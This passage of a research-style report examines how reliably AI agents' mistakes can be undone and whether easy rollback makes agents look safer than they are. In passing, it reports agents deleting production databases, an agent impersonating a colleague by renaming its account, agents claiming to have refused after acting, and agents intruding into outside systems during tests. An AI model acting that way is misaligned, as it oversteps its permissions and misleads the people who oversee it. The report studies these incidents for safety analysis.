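All four files gave the same result in every case. Leaving the file alone protects the later edit, but the agent's mistake stays until a person fixes it. Software that skips the file should alert someone instead of reporting that the undo is complete.

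Git's undo commands had similar problems. The researchers had an agent tool make a commit, then reversed it with a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and keeps the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. If a developer then committed again, git would create an ordinary commit that didn't record the merge.

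The same command can also undo the wrong commit. When another contributor had committed after the agent, going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this mistake, but left the agent's commit in place for someone to deal with.

In the database test where deleting the agent's table also removed a newer row, a check that only compared the database with its original state would have passed. The ROLLBACK command didn't undo changes to rows because the tool had committed each change before returning.

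A conditional update, such as "set the mug's price to $12 if it is still $1", worked better. If an employee has already corrected the price to $10, the command changes nothing. In the tests, conditional updates restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row, and otherwise kept the newer value.

The researchers chose these cases to test specific claims about undo commands, and used only two invented texts for each git and database case. The results therefore show how an undo can go wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

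### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat actions outside its own system. Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer $40, then hits an error and returns to a checkpoint from before the refund. Its restored context has no record of the refund, so it may send another, for a total of $80.

Ordinary programs guard against duplicate payments by attaching a unique key to each payment request. The payment provider ignores a second request with the same key. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a language model writes its request again each time it retries. The second request may have different wording and a different key, so the provider may treat it as a new refund.

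AgentRewind prevents part of this problem by reading the results of actions before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. But the refund came after the checkpoint, so the agent can learn of it only from the note it wrote before rewinding. If the note doesn't mention the refund, nothing in AgentRewind would stop the agent from issuing a second one.

According to Waghmare and Sufi, ACRFence, a 2026 system by Zheng and colleagues, records irreversible effects and uses that record to restrict what a restored agent may retry. Rolling back the agent must not roll back the record. The shop could get some of the same protection by having ordinary software create the key from the order number, so that every refund request for order 1042 has the same key. This would also block a legitimate second refund, such as one for another item in the same order, unless an employee approved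 it.

### What the tests leave out

An agent has to know about a mistake before it can undo it. In MettleBench, a program told the agent whenever its work failed a check, but the shop's agent would get no such message after emailing the wrong price.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses removed the faulty state. They used a language model to classify the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

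They also estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A note like AgentRewind's might have helped in some of these runs if the agent had understood what was wrong with the plan.

In another reported run, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner on a simulated company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

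Production systems also have many people and programs making changes at once, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test whether someone could change a file between the safety check and the restoration. They also did not test crashes, expired saved copies or permissions that had changed since the original action. An undo needs permission to write to the system, so an agent that can correct the mug's price can also set it wrongly again. The shop could avoid this by having a separate program carry out the undo with its own credentials.

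Few researchers have studied recovery in agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and found that 27 included any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The count of 27 is approximate, because two coders who separately labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. It also combines works on reversing a stored fact, a half-finished task or an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest of the three. The survey searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low count is probably not an oversight. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became corrupted, or what resources it took.

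## Does easy rollback make agent mistakes look less dangerous than they are?

Easy rollback may hide how often agents make mistakes, leading people to trust them with jobs where the same mistakes would last. If an agent deletes a table and staff restore it completely within the hour, the company permanently loses no data. After a year of such repairs, a manager who looks only at permanent losses might decide that the agent is careful and let it pay suppliers or write to patients, where backups help much less.

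### The argument in numbers

The number of permanent losses depends on how many errors an agent makes and how many of them somebody undoes:

permanent losses = errors × (1 − share undone)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors of equal size in software work and staff undo 95% of them, leaving 50 losses. If the same agent makes 1,000 errors of the same size in a field where people can undo only 20%, 800 losses remain. That is sixteen times as many, even though the agent is no more careless.

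A manager who sees only the 50 losses can't tell how careful the agent is, because that many losses could result from 1,000 errors with 95% undone or from about 63 errors with 20% undone.

Both percentages are invented because there appear to be no published figures for how many agent errors teams undo. Real errors also differ in size, and the few that nobody can undo may include the largest. For example, an agent that deletes a whole disk may delete the backups too.

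Low losses are still good news for the company with the backups. They are misleading only as a forecast for work with worse recovery, and only if three things are true:

- agents make many errors that recovery then hides;
- people take low losses as a sign of careful agents;
- agents make errors about as often when nobody can undo them.

Recovery hides some errors, but nobody knows how many. The harm rates of 18% to 33% in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* come only from test sessions with a known hazard, so they don't show how common errors are in ordinary work.

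Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring what an agent did instead of how much damage resulted. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that tests AI models, rates each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it hid. Restoring the system quickly would not change either score. Of the 44 incidents so far, 25 involve both kinds of behaviour. But the catalogue covers only deliberate acts against the user's intentions, so it would leave out an agent that emptied the wrong database by mistake.

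### Do people mistake a good recovery for a careful agent?

Research on near misses suggests that people often judge a decision by its outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

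In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, but they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. A manager could therefore know exactly how often an agent makes errors and still feel too comfortable with it.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Writing only "no data lost" in an incident report encourages the first interpretation. GitLab encouraged the second in its account of its 2017 outage by disclosing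 that an engineer had happened to make the copy that saved most of the data.

These findings don't apply to every restored database. Tinsley and colleagues count only good outcomes that depended on chance as near misses, and they exclude last-minute rescues. If the online shop restores a table from a backup it tests every night, the recovery depends little on luck, and the staff have good reason to trust their backups, though not the agent. The research applies better to PocketOS, which recovered its recent data from a copy at Railway that it could neither see nor request through the dashboard.

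Near misses don't always make people complacent, either. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study in which some people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which then missed them. This played only a minor part in their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. ScienceBlog reports on a study of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising problems as near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

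Similar warnings about AI rely more on analogy than on experiments. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger borrows a term Diane Vaughan coined for the process by which organisations get away with ignoring safety rules until doing so becomes normal. He lists wiping a production database among the mistakes agents already make. Willison (2025) quotes his claim that companies reduce human oversight because "it worked last time".

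Usage data partly fit this claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring prevents damage only if the user can step in soon enough, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

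News coverage can make agent mistakes look more dangerous than they are. Early reports on Replit and PocketOS said data was permanently lost, but it turned out to be recoverable. Someone who knows agents only from the news may therefore overestimate how much data they destroy. Correcting those reports lowers the count of permanent losses but not the count of errors, because both agents did delete live data.

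### Do agents take more care when nobody can undo the action?

The sixteen-fold difference holds only if an agent makes as many errors in one kind of work as in the other. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents adjust their behaviour to the kind of work. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two reservations fit, so the agent should find out which one the user means before cancelling. The researchers wrote 16 requests of this kind, across 14 subject areas, and made the actions irreversible.

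They then repeated some of the tests with 13 older models and a reversible action. They told the agent in the tool's description that the action could be undone, and gave it a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back before now acted more often. When the request named one clear record followed by an ambiguous one, four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool's description included a warning that it returned only the first match, three models acted 29 to 38 points more often.

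Some agents are more careful when an action is irreversible, so their record in software may exaggerate how often they would make errors elsewhere. But to cancel out the difference in recovery in the example, the agent would have to make 94% fewer errors, about 63 instead of 1,000. If it acted wrongly in 65% of reversible cases and 30% of irreversible ones, a gap within the range that Zhao and colleagues found, its 1,000 errors would fall to about 460. Of those, 80%, or about 370, would be losses, still more than seven times the 50 in software.

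Being able to undo an action also helps little if the user doesn't know that something may be wrong. In the tests with reversible actions, 12 models sometimes acted even though the search result showed a second match. Eleven of them told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

Zhao and colleagues did not run the reversible test on the newest models. In the irreversible version, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted when the search reported a second match. Opus 5.5 asked which reservation to cancel and gave as one reason that "cancelling can't be undone". That suggests irreversibility influenced its response, but without the reversible test we can't tell whether it would have acted differently if the cancellation could be undone.

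When nothing in the search result indicated a second reservation, the same three models cancelled the one they saw in 93% to 100% of runs. In a simulated shop where two customers had the same name and postcode, the two newest models tested changed the wrong customer's account in about one in five conversations when the search listed the wrong customer first. An agent that is careful about irreversible actions can still make these mistakes if it has no reason to suspect that it has the wrong record.

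*AgentAbstain* (2026), which predates the newest models, tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should not. The best model scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The ability to hold back was largely unrelated to the ability to complete tasks, so a better coding agent won't necessarily be better at stopping.

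### Checks outside software

Other fields may undo fewer errors but stop more of them before they take effect. A bank can hold a large payment until a second person approves it, and a pharmacist can question a prescription. Suppose such checks stop 900 of the agent's 1,000 errors. If people then undo 20% of the remaining 100, 80 losses remain, only 1.6 times as many as in software.

It is unclear whether checks designed for people would catch that many agent errors. Anthropic notes that developers can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. On Anthropic's API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

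There is some sign that people give agents less freedom in riskier work. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent worked:

| Work | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

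These are only three of the groups that Anthropic published as examples of high risk, and some of the work may have been simulated. The riskiest group on the list, hiding code that steals API keys, had an autonomy score of 8.0. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were safety tests.

### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions appear to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from customers' use of its API. Claude classified each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. About 8,000 of the calls appeared irreversible.

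Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, many jobs can include one, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a single job. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs with 100 calls would include at least one. The true share of jobs is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of jobs, such as customer service. Anthropic couldn't measure it because it had no reliable way to group a customer's calls into sessions.

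The figure also depends on which calls are in the sample. Nearly half came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives more weight to long jobs with many file edits. Many calls probably only read information. If three-quarters of all calls did, the irreversible share of the rest would be 3.2%.

Irreversible actions look much more common when you count the available tools instead of the calls agents make. Waghmare and Sufi classed 115 of the 536 tools in their registry as irreversible. Another 333 only read information, so the 115 are 57% of the tools that can change something. The labels are drafts, and agents don't use every tool equally often, but the comparison shows that agents can have the means to do permanent damage even when few of their calls are irreversible.

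A single call often doesn't show whether it can be reversed. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume would have looked the same whether or not Railway had another copy. Claude could judge only from the context it had, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026, and includes tests as well as real work. The 0.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. It doesn't measure how many were mistakes or how much harm they caused, and Anthropic notes that one error can have significant consequences.

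### Is software work low-stakes?

In *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect data on mistakes and retrain the system. He proposed the low-stakes case as an easier part of the alignment problem, in which researchers can look for the right objective without also having to rule out a single catastrophic decision.

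In his formal version, an AI system makes T decisions. The most that any one decision can cost is ρ, assuming that the system decides well from then on. The delay, k, is how many decisions pass before the system has learned from an earlier one. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always acts as intended, to be no more than roughly:

ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision falls over time. Suppose a bad decision can cost at most $1 and the delay is 1,000 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit after a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 each. After 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents each. But if one decision can cost $100,000, as deleting a small company's database might, the limit after 100 million decisions is $1 trillion, or $10,000 each, which is no protection at all. (Mathematicians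 can prove limits of this kind for some simple systems. Christiano argues that neural networks should behave similarly but has no proof.)

Some software work comes close to meeting his condition. If an agent edits committed code on its own branch, a bad edit wastes a few minutes of the developer's time. Work that gives an agent a production password doesn't meet the condition, because the agent can delete a database within seconds, long before anyone could retrain the model.

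Good recovery lowers ρ. If the shop keeps an hourly backup that the agent can't reach, the worst deletion causes an outage and loses an hour of orders instead of the whole database. This makes the agent's work safer, but the agent's results there are weak evidence of how it would behave where ρ is high. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, so the damage it does includes everything that follows from it.

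Even low-stakes work can go badly wrong. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand. The bug that blanked customers' postcodes is a simple example, because each change was minor and nobody noticed until the old backups had expired.

In a later comment on his post, a reader argues that researchers have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and that many risk scenarios now depend on an AI system changing the world abruptly and irreversibly. The reader gives no data for this. If the claim is right, agents could do very well at work where mistakes can be undone and still be dangerous, because the remaining risk would come from decisions that such work doesn't test.

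One advantage of recoverable mistakes is that people can learn from them without lasting damage. Replit separated its development and production databases after a deletion that its user could undo. AI companies can also turn reported accidents into tests, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* suggests rerunning its rebuilt incidents before each model release. But this requires somebody to record the mistake. If the shop's staff restore a table in five minutes and tell nobody, they recover the table but learn nothing from the mistake. Dillon and Tinsley make the same point about near misses, which they call a missed opportunity for both the manager and the organisation.

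### Disclosure

Some of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 would add little to a count of lost data. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents also intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

After an intrusion, an organisation can restore altered files from backup and replace passwords that the intruder may have seen, but it can't make leaked private information, such as a patient's diagnosis, secret again. Waghmare and Sufi therefore always class a disclosure as irreversible.

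Agents can also be wrong about whether their actions have real effects. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* describes separate tests in which Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access. A partner had left the machines connected, and Claude searched for the information it needed on a real network that it took to be simulated. Even a model that is very careful about irreversible actions may not be careful if it has good reason to think that nothing it does will last.

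### An experiment to separate errors from recovery

Researchers could find out how much low losses result from careful agents rather than from repairs by measuring errors before anyone fixes them. They would give the same agent the same tasks in isolated copies of a system. In half of the runs, they would tell the agent that staff can undo any change, and in the other half that changes are permanent. A program would record each harmful change as soon as it happened.

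Each task should also have a control version without the hazard, as in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Staff who don't know which runs went wrong would then have to find and repair the damage, some with good backups and others with poor ones. This would give a separate recovery rate that accounts for errors nobody noticed in time.

The invented results below show how to tell the explanations apart. In each case, the agent makes 320 errors in 1,000 runs when it reads that changes are reversible. Rollback undoes 95% of these errors, leaving 16 losses.

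| Effect of reading that changes are permanent | Errors in 1,000 runs | Losses if staff undo 95% | Losses if staff undo 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 16 | 256 |
| Half as many errors | 160 | 8 | 128 |
| One-sixteenth as many errors | 20 | 1 | 16 |

Only in the last row does the agent's extra care make up for the worse recovery.

Researchers would need about 200 runs with each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%, assuming the usual 5% threshold for significance. They would also need many different tasks, because repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. Models that recognise a test might behave more carefully than they would in real use.

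A second experiment could test managers who decide how much to trust an agent. Each would read the same account of an agent deleting a customer table, with one of four endings: the staff restore it from a tested backup, they find a forgotten copy by luck, they never recover it, or the table turns out to be unused. The managers would then decide whether the agent may issue refunds without approval. Since the agent does the same thing in every version, if managers allowed refunds more often after reading about a restoration than after reading about a permanent loss, the recovery would be affecting their view of the agent.

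Companies could collect some of this evidence from ordinary work by recording every agent task and every repair that follows. Suppose the shop's agent completes 10,000 tasks in a year, and staff find 20 harmful errors and undo 19 of them. The shop can then calculate an error rate of 0.2% and a recovery rate of 95%, which it couldn't do from the one lasting loss alone. To estimate how many errors staff missed, the shop would also have to check a random sample of the tasks that seemed to go well.
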